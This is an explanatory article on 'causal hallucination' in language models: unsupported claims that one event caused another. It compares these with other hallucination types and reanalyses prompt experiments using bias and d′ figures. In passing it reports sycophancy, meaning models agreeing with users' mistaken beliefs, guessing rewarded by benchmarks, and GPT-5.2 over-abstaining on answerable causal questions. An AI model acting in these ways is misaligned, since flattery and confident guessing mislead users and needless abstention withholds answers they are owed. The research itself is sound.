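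The thesis explains why a model may be right about altitude and wrong about something else, since it repeats false statements as readily as true ones. But it doesn't predict a tendency to answer "Yes", because a model that only repeats its training text has nothing to repeat about two events the text never mentions. To explain causal hallucination, the thesis also has to assume that the text asserts causes much more often than it denies them. That assumption is reporting bias again, with the same difficulties.

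There is good evidence that repetition plays a part. Feng and colleagues found that the open models OLMo and BLOOM were more accurate about causal relations that appeared more often in their training text. Accuracy also rose with the number of mentions when the relations were made up of nonsense words, which suggests that the pattern isn't only because frequent relations are easier. Feng and colleagues also cite a finding by Kıcıman and colleagues that when GPT-4 was shown part of a table from a well-known test of causal direction, it could fill in 61% of the rest. High scores on that test may therefore be partly due to memorization.

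Other results don't fit the view that models only repeat causal facts they have read. Llama 2 had never read that "event12" could not have caused "event10", yet it usually drew that conclusion from their order. It did much worse with counterfactual statements. When told that Y would not have occurred without X, the 7-billion-parameter model inferred that X caused Y in 29% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing. Joshi and colleagues conclude that models may infer little beyond the causal facts they have read, which partly supports Zečević and colleagues. They also mention Lampinen and colleagues, who found that models trained from scratch could learn strategies that carried over to causal structures they had never seen.

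The thesis also has a conceptual weakness. Zečević and colleagues call a model causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right fact about an intervention, regardless of where the fact came from. By that definition, a parrot that repeats the right sentence about altitude is causal with respect to altitude. Their claim that language models "cannot be causal" needs a stricter definition, under which a model must have derived the fact from something like measurements. The difference starts to matter to users when they ask about events that nobody has written about.

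Current models can sometimes answer such questions if they can experiment, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on the simpler part of ACED. The theorem did not rule this out because it concerns observation alone. But the woman who pastes thirty days of coffee and sleep data into a chat window gives the model only observations, so the theorem applies in full, just as it would to a statistician.

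## How does it differ from other kinds of hallucination?

In most hallucinations, the model invents something, such as a book nobody wrote or a bicycle that isn't in the photograph it is describing. In a causal hallucination, the model can report every event correctly but claim a causal link between them that lacks support. Suppose a local paper prints a photograph of the town square above this notice: "The library closed for repairs on Monday. On Wednesday the bakery across the square cut its prices." A user gives both to a chat model and asks for the news. The model's answer could be wrong in several ways.

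| Error | What the model writes | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The library opened in 1887 | The town's records |
| Invented reference | A council report called *A Library for All* recommended the repairs | A search for the report |
| Contradiction of the source | The bakery raised its prices | The notice |
| Addition to the source | The repairs will take six weeks | The notice, which gives no end date |
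| Absent object | A bicycle is leaning against the library | The photograph |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | "Yes, on Friday", after the user says the library closed on Friday | The notice |
| Causal hallucination | The bakery cut its prices because the library had closed | The notice doesn't state the link, but only the baker may know whether it exists |

The causal claim might be true, if the bakery depended on the library's visitors, but the model had no grounds for it. In explaining the claim, the model may also invent an event, such as the bakery losing customers when the library closed.

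Researchers call agreement with a user's mistaken belief "sycophancy". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tendency to please human evaluators, often by sacrificing truth. Sycophancy can produce the same sentence about the bakery if the user believes that the closure caused the price cut. One way to tell the two errors apart is to have the user doubt the link. A sycophantic model would then doubt it too, while a model prone to causal hallucination would still assert it. The question in Gao and colleagues' main tests contained no opinion about the events, so GPT-4 had no stated belief to agree with when it answered "Yes".

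### Objects that are not in the picture

Image models make an error that resembles causal hallucination more closely than an invented reference does. POPE, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether models can tell if a given object is in an image. Half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no" (*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, 2026). In one version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with what the image shows, such as skis for a snowboarding scene. A model that relies on which things usually appear together will wrongly answer "yes".

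*CAST* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, said "yes" to 1,360 of 1,500 objects that were present and 274 of 1,500 that were absent, on the version of the test that asks about common objects. Applying the formulas for causal pairs to these counts gives a lean of 9 percentage points towards "yes" and a d′ of 2.2. GPT-4 had a much stronger lean on EventStoryLine (53 points) and poorer discrimination (a d′ of 1.4).

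The remedy proposed in *CAST*, steering the model's visual attention, cut false "yes" answers from 274 to 120 but also cut correct ones from 1,360 to 1,277. The model's lean toward "yes" changed from +9 to −7 and d′ rose only to 2.4, so more than half of the improvement on absent objects came from a higher threshold for answering "yes".

The answer keys also share a weakness. According to *RePOPE* (2025), POPE assumes that any object the annotators left unmarked is absent, and the tests on news sentences likewise treat unmarked pairs of events as non-causal. An annotator can resolve doubt about an object by looking at the picture again, but looking at the square again would not show why the bakery cut its prices.

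### Where it fits in the taxonomies

An older scheme, which researchers developed for tasks such as summarising, has two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and extrinsic ones make claims that the source can't confirm. Huang and colleagues built a scheme for chat models on top of it:

- **Factuality hallucinations** conflict with the real world or can't be verified against it. The model may name the wrong entity (Edison invented the telephone) or state the wrong relation (Edison invented the light bulb, which he only improved). It may also make an unverifiable claim or an "overclaim", which goes further than the evidence.
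- **Faithfulness hallucinations** depart from the user's instruction, from the text the user supplied, or from the model's own reasoning.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same two main types. Neither scheme has a separate category for causal hallucination, although Bing Qin and Ting Liu co-wrote both Huang and colleagues' survey and the paper that applied the term to ChatGPT.

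How to classify an unsupported causal claim depends on what the user asked. If the user asked what the notice says, the claim about the bakery is a failure of faithfulness. If the user asked about the world, a cause known to be false is a wrong relation, and one without good evidence is an overclaim. Huang and colleagues illustrate overclaims with the causal statement that the construction of the Eiffel Tower sparked the global green architecture movement. Questions about data fit these categories least well. A model that tells the woman with the sleep diary that her thirty days of records prove coffee shortens her sleep contradicts neither those records nor any known fact.

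*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into 11 types. One type, "baseless information", covers unsupported content in tasks that require the model to stick to its source, which describes the bakery claim well. Another, "factual inference error", includes mistakes in the order of cause and effect, along with confused dates and people. The paper's 14-billion-parameter detector correctly classified texts as containing hallucinations or not 89% of the time. For factual inference errors, however, its F1 was only 26.9%, and it often labelled them "no hallucination". Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited background knowledge. The score does not measure detection of causal errors alone, because the type includes many other errors.

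*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that the field has yet to agree on one. Even if it did, causal hallucination would be hard to classify, because all of these schemes classify individual outputs and the term refers to a tendency. For example, a model that answers "Yes" to every question will be correct when asked about a real cause, and no taxonomy would count that answer as a hallucination, even though the same tendency produced it.

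### Hallucination, illusion or bias?

Gao and colleagues call the tendency a hallucination, and once an "illusion problem". Mai and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2 on ambiguous stories, keep the two ideas apart. They reserve "hallucination" for content that is fabricated, incorrect or unverifiable, and use "illusory pattern perception" (IPP) for a relation that the evidence doesn't support, even if every individual statement is accurate. They define it as a difference:

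IPP = E_M(S, r) − E_evid(S, r)

S is the evidence, r is a possible relation between things mentioned in it, and M is the model or person judging it. The first term is how strong M takes the relation to be, and the second is how strong a relation the evidence supports. If the notice about the library justified a rating of 2 out of 7 and a model gave 6, the difference would be 4. The hard part is agreeing on what rating the evidence justifies.

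The distinction between causal hallucination and other kinds is not sharp. "The bakery cut its prices because the library had closed" is an unverifiable statement, so it meets Mai and colleagues' own definition of a hallucination. Huang and colleagues already count a wrong relation between real things as a hallucination. Mai and colleagues add a measure of degree, which is better than a true-or-false label for describing a model that overrates weak evidence.

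"Bias" is a better name for what the Causal Hallucination Rate measures. Zhao and Yan say that a value above zero indicates causal hallucination, but that a value below zero on the same scale means a "bias in that direction", towards "No". *CAST* calls the corresponding tendency in image models "yes-bias" and describes it as the main form of object hallucination.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how a bias can produce a hallucination. A model summarising a news item about a Dr. Kim added that Dr. Kim was from South Korea, which the item did not mention. Linking names to nationalities is the bias, and the added detail is the hallucination. Similarly, a tendency to answer "Yes" is a bias, and each unsupported causal claim it produces is a hallucination.

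But "bias" can't replace "causal hallucination" altogether. A model that is poor at telling causes from non-causes will invent causes even if it favours neither answer. On Munin1, the large medical graph, models reported many false causes while apparently leaning towards "No". Many readers also associate "bias" with prejudice against groups of people, which is partly how Mai and colleagues use it.

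### Why checking the facts is not enough

A search for the council report would probably show that the reference was invented, because catalogues and search engines list most published reports. There is no similar catalogue of causes, and writers seldom record that one event did not cause another, so the lack of any document linking the library to the bakery is weak evidence either way.

A formal definition can have the same problem. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework, published by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, in which a fact is any statement that appears in the range of documents the training text comes from. If no such document discusses the library and the bakery together, asserting the link and denying it are both hallucinations. "Lung cancer causes smoking", which appears in some training text, would count as a fact.

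Automatic checkers often break an answer into small facts and verify each one separately. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a test that such checkers are expected to fail. The test starts with 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events and retold them in a shuffled order. Every event was still true to the source, but the new order could imply a false cause. In one original summary, Mike is violent before Amy leaves him and goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

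FactScore, which checks a text fact by fact, had an AUROC of 50.5% at telling accurate summaries from altered ones, where chance is 50%. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind FactScore in this test, reached 64.2% when it judged each summary as a whole, the best result of the 17 methods tested.

These figures show that checking facts separately can miss a misleading whole. But the altered summaries put events in the wrong order, and a checker could look for that error. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that compares the order of events with the source, and it did better than the other fact-by-fact methods. It would not catch the claim about the bakery, because the model has both days right. Human judges confirmed that nearly all the altered summaries they examined had changed in meaning, but they did not confirm that each change concerned a cause. All the methods date from 2025 or earlier, and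 a current model that read the whole text might do better.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also reveal an invented fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Repetition may not reveal a causal hallucination, because a model that infers causes too readily may give the same unsupported "Yes" every time. Rewording the question is more useful, since answers that different prompts agreed on were somewhat more likely to be correct in the tests on named variables.

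### Does rewarded guessing explain it?

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from text full of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. In the second stage, developers tune the model to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores zero on such tests, so guessing raises the model's expected score.

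This explains why a model answers when it should hold back, but not why it answers "Yes". If only correct answers earn points, "No" is the better guess whenever a pair is less likely than not to be causal. On Causal-TimeBank, where about 4% of the pairs are causal, a model that always answered "No" would score about 96%, while GPT-4 scored 41.4%.

GPT-4 had no information about how rare causes were in that dataset. People may mostly ask about links they already suspect, in which case "Yes" would be a sensible guess in everyday use but a bad one on this test. Without an assumption like this, the account must also include something that specifically favours "Yes", such as reporting bias.

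Kalai and colleagues' theory does cover questions with two options. For questions with C options, exactly one of them right, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

Here "opt" is the lowest error rate any model of the same type could achieve when sorting right answers from wrong ones with a single cut-off on its probabilities. With two options, opt is multiplied by 1, so the model's error rate must be at least opt. But the bound counts false "Yes" and false "No" answers together, so it would also hold for a model that missed most causes and invented none.

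Missing knowledge also doesn't explain many causal errors well. The notice states no link between the library and the bakery, and a model needs no other information to detect this. Kalai and colleagues discuss a closer parallel, in which DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute the error to the model being poorly suited to the task, because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

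The evidence conflicts on whether causal hallucination rises and falls with other kinds, as we would expect if they had the same origin. Gao and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported fewer hallucinations on other tasks as it upgraded ChatGPT, while the model became more inclined to assert causes. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for a shared origin in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*. They trained four open models to write out a causal graph before answering, and report a 10% improvement on HaluEval, a test that pairs hallucinated texts with factual ones. But they also mixed 10,000 general instruction examples into the training, so better causal reasoning may not account for all of the gain.

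### Retrieval and abstention

Retrieval means giving the model relevant documents, usually from a search, before it answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations. It should help with general questions that researchers have studied, such as whether coffee disturbs sleep. It is much less useful for the bakery example, because the user has already supplied the only relevant text. A search might even hurt by returning more articles that mention both businesses, which a model with a low threshold could take as support for a causal link.

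Direct tests of retrieval on causal and non-causal pairs are hard to find. But a retrieved document could describe circumstances that weaken a familiar link, and in Feng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o said "Yes" less often when given such descriptions. Kalai and colleagues warn, however, that search may not help with errors like the miscounted letters, and that a model that learned to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing.

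Abstention is more promising, because it addresses the lack of evidence directly. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model gives the bakery link a 60% chance, its expected score for "Yes" is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so it should abstain.

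The scheme works only if the model's confidence rises with its accuracy. On named variables it did not, so a cut-off based on stated confidence would have been more likely to discard right answers than wrong ones.

With causal questions, "I don't know" also blurs the difference between a model not knowing the answer and the evidence not being enough to settle it. If the woman asks whether her diary proves that coffee shortens her sleep, "these records can't show that" is correct and should get full marks. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* scores answers this way. Its benchmark includes cases that deliberately omit essential information, such as which event came first. To earn credit for a "Wise Refusal", the model has to recognise that the case is open, identify the missing information, and say what would follow if it were known.

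A model can also abstain too much, as GPT-5.2 did when it gave conditional answers to questions that had definite ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that earlier research on abstention had not examined whether a model abstains in one context but not in another when it has the same knowledge, particularly on causal questions. The models in its experiment on business figures did this.

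## What happens when the prompt is changed?

Changing the prompt can make a chat model answer "Yes" to nearly every pair of events, or "No" to most of them. In most published tests, it has much less effect on how well the model tells causal pairs from non-causal ones. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who varied the prompt in several ways, mostly with text-davinci-003 on news sentences from EventStoryLine.

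Gao and colleagues do not report the Causal Hallucination Rate (CHR) or d′, which measures discrimination, so the tables below add both, calculated from their accuracies. A prompt that only moves the threshold changes the CHR but leaves d′ at about 1.1, its value for the plain question.

### Solved examples

Gao and colleagues drew most of their solved examples at random from the training data and put the same ones before every test question. For the last two rows of the table, they instead chose the training examples most similar to each test question.

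| Examples in the prompt | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right | CHR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 67.7% | +6.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 causal, 2 non-causal | 92.4% | 35.3% | +57.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 causal, 2 non-causal | 96.3% | 26.1% | +70.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 causal, 4 non-causal | 95.9% | 27.1% | +68.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 causal, 4 non-causal | 98.4% | 18.2% | +80.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 causal, 2 non-causal | 92.8% | 38.2% | +54.6 | 1.2 |
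| 4 causal, 48 non-causal | 71.7% | 77.0% | −5.3 | 1.3 |
| 40 causal, 20 non-causal | 86.1% | 59.1% | +27.0 | 1.3 |
| The most similar one | 85.3% | 50.1% | +35.2 | 1.1 |
| The four most similar | 95.6% | 28.0% | +67.6 | 1.1 |

With two causal and four non-causal examples in the prompt, the model called 98.4% of the causal pairs causal, but also 81.8% of the non-causal pairs. A lower threshold for calling a pair causal accounts for nearly all of this. If the model had distinguished the two kinds of pairs no better than before, but had lowered its threshold until it accepted 81.8% of the non-causal pairs, it would have found 97.8% of the causal ones.

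Small differences in d′ mean little here, because each row seems to come from a single random draw of examples, and another draw might give a different result. The rows also do not all cover the same pairs. The paper's overall accuracies imply that about 18% of the pairs were causal in the tests with three to six random examples, and about 16% in the tests with more examples or similar ones.

It is unclear why examples should lower the threshold. Gao and colleagues suggest that examples bring out abilities the model already has, and that it is better at recognising causes than non-causes. With six examples, the model said "Yes" less often when four were causal and two non-causal than when two were causal and four non-causal, and so did text-davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo. These results contradict the simpler guess that the model copies the most common answer in its examples.

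The test with the four most similar examples provides stronger evidence against copying. Gao and colleagues split its results by how many of the four examples were causal.

| Labels of the four examples | Share of test pairs that were causal | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 non-causal | 6.4% | 98.4% | 21.8% |
| 1 causal, 3 non-causal | 18.9% | 88.8% | 27.5% |
| 2 causal, 2 non-causal | 25.2% | 88.6% | 36.3% |
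| 3 causal, 1 non-causal | 46.6% | 89.5% | 47.1% |
| 4 causal | 80.6% | 95.3% | 35.7% |

The labels of similar examples strongly predicted the answer. When all four examples were non-causal, copying their label would have been right 93.6% of the time. Text-davinci-003 was right 26.7% of the time, because it still answered "Yes" for most of the non-causal pairs. Gao and colleagues suggest that examples of only one kind give the model no contrast from which to work out the task. The groups contain different test pairs, some of which may be harder than others, so the table cannot establish the effect of the labels themselves.

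The order of the examples mattered less. With the causal examples first, the model got 97.1% of the causal pairs and 23.4% of the non-causal pairs right. With the non-causal examples first, the figures were 92.8% and 29.0%. Three random orders gave results between these, within a percentage point of one another.

Only the prompt with 52 examples removed the lean towards "Yes". It raised accuracy on non-causal pairs by 9.3 points, to 77.0%, but lowered accuracy on causal pairs from 74.4% to 71.7%. Gao and colleagues dismiss this result as improving one at the expense of the other, but the gain was much larger than the loss. Raising the threshold for answering "Yes" alone, until the model got 77.0% of non-causal pairs right, would have lowered accuracy on causal pairs to about 65%. Requiring both accuracies to rise, as Gao and colleagues do, is therefore stricter than requiring the model to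 get better at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones. The improvement is modest, and the model still got more than one in five of each kind wrong.

Examples affected the other two models differently. For gpt-3.5-turbo, d′ stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 with every set of examples, while accuracy on non-causal pairs fell from 54.4% to as low as 26.6%. For text-davinci-002, d′ rose from 0.7 to between 0.8 and 0.9. With one causal and two non-causal examples, its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on causal pairs and from 43.1% to 43.8% on non-causal pairs. This is the only one of Gao and colleagues' prompt changes that raised both accuracies.

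Lowering the threshold for answering "Yes" can help a model that answers "No" too often. On the yes-or-no questions from e-CARE, text-davinci-003 with the plain prompt got 41.0% of the causal pairs right and 86.4% of the non-causal ones. Adding four causal and two non-causal examples to the prompt changed these figures to 72.7% and 66.5%. Half of the pairs in this test are causal, so overall accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.6%. The other four sets of examples also raised overall accuracy.

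About half of that gain came from a better-placed threshold. With its original d′ of 0.9, the model could have reached about 67% by putting its threshold halfway between the two kinds of pair. The rest came from a small rise in discrimination, to a d′ of 1.0.

Chan and colleagues found the same two effects in gpt-3.5-turbo when they gave it one hand-picked example for each possible answer. On multiple-choice questions, where a tendency to say "Yes" can't affect the score, the examples raised accuracy from 94.8% to 97.0% on COPA and from 74.8% to 78.6% on e-CARE. The e-CARE scores correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.9 to 1.1.

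Adding examples to the prompt cut the model's accuracy on HeadlineCause by about half. The model got better at recognising causes and effects but worse at recognising unrelated headlines. Examples improved the multiple-choice scores, but those scores don't show that examples can also make a model report causal links that don't exist.

### Reasoning before the answer

Gao and colleagues tested two kinds of chain-of-thought prompt on text-davinci-003. One added "Let's think step by step" to the question, and the other gave the model solved examples with the reasoning written out by hand. Each cell below gives the percentage of causal pairs the model got right, followed by the percentage of non-causal pairs it got right.

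| Prompt | EventStoryLine | d′ | e-CARE | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.4 / 67.7 | 1.1 | 41.0 / 86.4 | 0.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 32.8 / 42.4 | – | 47.4 / 80.7 | 0.8 |
| Reasoned examples: 4 causal, 2 non-causal | 97.1 / 41.1 | 1.7 | 84.6 / 51.1 | 1.0 |
| Reasoned examples: 4 causal, 4 non-causal | 86.2 / 48.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 / 50.2 | 1.1 |
| Reasoned examples: 4 causal, 8 non-causal | 76.8 / 62.4 | 1.0 | 82.9 / 52.9 | 1.0 |

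The result for "Let's think step by step" on EventStoryLine is hard to believe. The model did worse than a coin flip on both causal and non-causal pairs. The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 37.0%. That would require more than half of the pairs to be causal, but fewer than a fifth were. Gao and colleagues blame the poor quality of the model's reasoning. Alternatively, many replies may never have reached a clear "Yes" or "No" and been counted as wrong, in which case the formula for d′ does not apply. On e-CARE, the same phrase changed little.

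The prompt with four causal and two non-causal reasoned examples is the clearest exception to the pattern of a moving threshold. It did better than the same numbers of examples without reasoning on both causal pairs (97.1% against 92.8%) and non-causal pairs (41.1% against 38.2%). With a threshold halfway between the two kinds, its d′ of about 1.7 would give about 80% accuracy on each, compared with 71% at the plain prompt's d′. Written reasoning may therefore have improved the model's ability to tell causal from non-causal pairs, even though it also became more inclined to say "Yes".

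Adding two more non-causal examples erased that gain, lowering d′ to 1.0. It is unclear why two extra examples would make a model so much worse at telling causes from non-causes. The high value may partly reflect the particular examples, or the formula, which is sensitive to small changes when a rate is close to 100%. In any case, the model called 59% of the non-causal pairs causal with this prompt, compared with 32% with the plain question.

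Gao and colleagues observed that the model wrote worse reasoning for non-causal pairs than for causal ones. Their examples may have contributed to this. In one causal example, about an earthquake that injured people in southern Iran, the reasoning takes facts from the sentence, adds that strong earthquakes typically cause casualties, and concludes that the pair is causal. The model's answer about the Detroit gunman has the same form and even uses the word "Typically", but the general rule it adds does not fit the case.

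The only reason given in the non-causal example from the news sentences is that "struck" and "quake" describe a single event. That reason can't be used to reject a causal link between two separate events, such as the gunman's arrival and his flight. The prompt therefore demonstrated how to connect two events, but not how to decide that a connection is too weak.

A reasoned example for e-CARE is worse. In it, a girl's mother abandoned her, and the head of an orphanage decides to find a kind person to adopt her. The reasoning given is that there is "no correlation" between the two events, and the answer is "No". Most people would say that the abandonment is why the girl needs adopting, so a model that learned from this example would learn something false about causes.

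Zhao and Yan repeated the test on two small open models with the same news sentences. They either asked the models to reason step by step or gave them one causal and one non-causal example with long reasoning written by a much larger model. The two accuracies in the table are calculated from the CHR and mean accuracy they report.

| Model and prompt | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right | CHR | Mean accuracy |
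|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, plain | 94.7% | 11.2% | +83.5 | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, step by step | 86.4% | 16.6% | +69.8 | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, two examples | 90.1% | 20.5% | +69.6 | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, plain | 93.8% | 17.4% | +76.4 | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, step by step | 81.0% | 20.5% | +60.4 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, two examples | 75.6% | 17.2% | +58.4 | 46.4% |

Both prompts lowered the CHR of both models, whereas small sets of examples had raised it in text-davinci-003. This is partly because these small models already leaned so strongly toward reporting causes that the lean could hardly get worse. But a lower CHR is not always an improvement. With two examples, Llama 3.2 1B reported just as many false causes as before, and its CHR fell by 18 points only because it missed more of the real ones. Mean accuracy rose only for Qwen2.5 1.5B with two examples, by about two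 points.

Zhao and Yan also ran three more elaborate prompting methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B. With Dr.ECI, which breaks the question into steps based on principles of causal inference, the model said "Yes" every time, giving a CHR of 100. MuTQA lowered the CHR to 46, but its mean accuracy of 28.8% implies that the model got only 52% of the causal pairs and 6% of the non-causal ones right. These low accuracies suggest that many replies were unusable.

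The figures reported for MRBalance, in which several copies of a model debate in assigned roles, cannot be right, because they imply that the model got 100.3% of the causal pairs correct. Zhao and Yan also tested these methods on a very small model, with 1.5 billion weights, instead of the models that other researchers built them for. A model that small may be unable to follow a long procedure, so the failures are weak evidence of how the methods work on a capable model.

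Step-by-step reasoning did better in the test with ambiguous stories, where adding "Let's think step by step" brought the models' ratings closer to the human average. Mai and colleagues report that the ratings of three GPT models were still about 14% above it. The paper does not report how the phrase affected ratings for the versions of the stories with direct evidence for or against a link. Without those ratings, we cannot tell whether reasoning made the models better at judging evidence or only more cautious.

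### Rewording the question

Gao and colleagues also changed how the question worded causation, again with text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine. One version defined a cause counterfactually, as something without which the effect would not have happened. Another added the words "one-step" to discourage the model from linking events too freely. The rest used different causal expressions.

| Wording | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right | CHR | d′ |
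|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.4% | 67.7% | +6.7 | 1.1 |
| Counterfactual | 98.5% | 0.8% | +97.7 | −0.2 |
| "one-step" | 44.4% | 91.7% | −47.3 | 1.2 |
| "lead to" | 88.3% | 46.5% | +41.8 | 1.1 |
| "give rise to" | 90.8% | 53.7% | +37.1 | 1.4 |
| "bring about" | 87.1% | 53.1% | +34.0 | 1.2 |
| "result in" | 83.3% | 59.5% | +23.8 | 1.2 |
| "so that" | 81.2% | 59.9% | +21.3 | 1.1 |
| "in order to" | 70.1% | 60.9% | +9.2 | 0.8 |

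The counterfactual question was useless because the model judged nearly every pair to be causal. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poor counterfactual reasoning. The question might work better in a model that reasons well about counterfactuals.

The word "one-step" had the opposite effect, lowering text-davinci-003's false-positive rate from 32% to 8%, but the model also missed more than half of the real causes. A higher threshold for calling a pair causal again explains most of this. If the model had rejected 91.7% of the non-causal pairs with no change in its ability to tell the two kinds apart, it would have found 39% of the causal pairs, and it actually found 44%. Some of the misses may be correct answers to the new question, because "one-step" suggests a direct cause and EventStoryLine's annotators accepted some indirect ones.

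This prompt also had the highest overall accuracy of those tried on EventStoryLine, at 84.4%. About 84% of the pairs were non-causal, so a model that always answered "No" would have scored about the same.

Text-davinci-003 leaned only slightly towards "Yes" at first, so adding "one-step" made it lean clearly towards "No". GPT-4 had a much lower threshold for answering "Yes" and discriminated better. If "one-step" had raised its threshold by the same amount, GPT-4 would have got about 78% of the causal pairs and 74% of the non-causal pairs right, instead of 94.7% and 41.4%. Gao and colleagues did not try this, and GPT-4 might have responded differently. But by this calculation, a prompt that only moves the threshold could remove most of the bias from a model that already discriminates fairly well.

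The causal expressions differed in both respects. The d′ was 1.4 with "give rise to" and 0.8 with "in order to". Gao and colleagues conclude that expressions with the same meaning to people may mean different things to ChatGPT, which makes it hard to explain causality in a prompt. But "in order to" expresses a purpose, not a cause. An earthquake can lead to injuries, but it doesn't happen in order to cause them. The differences between near-synonyms are better evidence for their conclusion. The model got 46.5% of the non-causal pairs right with "lead to" and 59.5% with "result in".

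None of these prompts included the rules that EventStoryLine's annotators followed. A prompt could state, for example, that enabling conditions count as causes and that reporting verbs don't. Adding these rules would test whether some of the model's errors occur because the prompt doesn't specify which links the dataset counts as causal.

Gao and colleagues also tried open-ended questions, because Arora and colleagues had found that these often get better answers than yes-or-no questions. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo to find the causes itself instead of asking it about a given pair.

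| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a causal relationship between these two events? | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| List the cause-effect pairs in the sentence | 4.8% | 16.3% |
| Extract any causal pairs, or answer "None" | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Is there a causal relationship? Extract it, or answer "No" | 14.1% | 10.4% |
| List the events causally related to a given event | 6.3% | 54.0% |

All four open-ended prompts did much worse, even though an answer counted as correct if it shared one word with the cause and one with the effect in the answer key. Little can be concluded about causal hallucination from these figures. The model also had to pick out the events, which ChatGPT does badly according to Gao and colleagues, and its answer could be marked wrong if it named a real cause that the annotators had not marked as an event. Nor can a false-positive rate or d′ be calculated, because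 the number of non-causal pairs the model could have listed is undefined.

Chan and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo a longer prompt that explained the relationship between the event and its options. On HeadlineCause, this raised accuracy only from 71.4% to 72.7%, whereas adding examples had sharply lowered it. On e-CARE, the longer prompt raised multiple-choice accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%, slightly more than examples did.

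Mai and colleagues told three small open models to outline alternative explanations, weigh the evidence for and against, avoid overconfidence and acknowledge uncertainty. The table gives the models' ratings of the ambiguous stories, where 4 means "uncertain".

| Model | Plain prompt | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.94 | 4.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.12 | 3.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.14 | 3.44 |

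The reminder had a larger effect than most prompts in these studies, and it brought Llama's and Gemma's ratings much closer to the midpoint. But DeepSeek's model was already at the midpoint, and its ratings fell below it by about as much as they would if the reminder simply lowered every rating. The reminder was also close to an instruction to doubt the connection. Testing whether it improved the models' judgement would require adding it to the stories with direct evidence as well, and checking that those ratings stayed high.

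Even irrelevant instructions changed the models' answers. Given stories with the same evidence, models reported stronger connections when Mai and colleagues told them to answer as a child than when told to answer as an elderly person.

### Five prompt styles on newer open models

The broadest comparison of prompts is in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, which used five styles of prompt in its test on named variables. The simplest gave only the variables' names and the general subject. The other four added definitions, and three of those also included a request for reasoning, five solved examples, or both.

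The table shows the paper's results for each style, averaged over the 12 models. "Confident false positives" is the share of unrelated or distantly related pairs for which a model said "Yes" with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

| Prompt | Recall | Precision | Confident false positives | Models with their best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35% | 21% | 9.5% | 0 |
| Definitions | 47% | 23% | 12.1% | 6 |
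| Definitions and reasoning | 59% | 21% | 21.5% | 3 |
| Definitions and examples | 66% | 16% | 25.0% | 2 |
| Definitions, examples and reasoning | 72% | 16% | 42.5% | 1 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the models found more of the true arrows but also confidently added more false ones. The paper concludes that prompt style mainly shifts the balance between precision and recall, and that no style is consistently best. The prompt with only definitions had the highest F1 for six of the seven smaller models, while the five larger models did best with either reasoning or examples.

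Definitions are the most promising addition to the prompt. They raised F1 in 11 of the 12 models, and raised both precision and recall in eight of them. Unlike definitions, examples and instructions to reason give the model no information about the two variables in question, and in these tests they mainly led the models to draw more arrows.

That effect can be large. For example, with definitions and examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B found 25% of the arrows in Munin1, the large medical graph, and wrongly drew an arrow for about 6% of the other pairs. When the prompt also asked for reasoning and included reasoning in its examples, the model found 91% of the arrows but wrongly drew one for about 72% of the other pairs. Its d′ was 0.9 with the first prompt and 0.8 with the second, so the second prompt made it no better at recognising causes.

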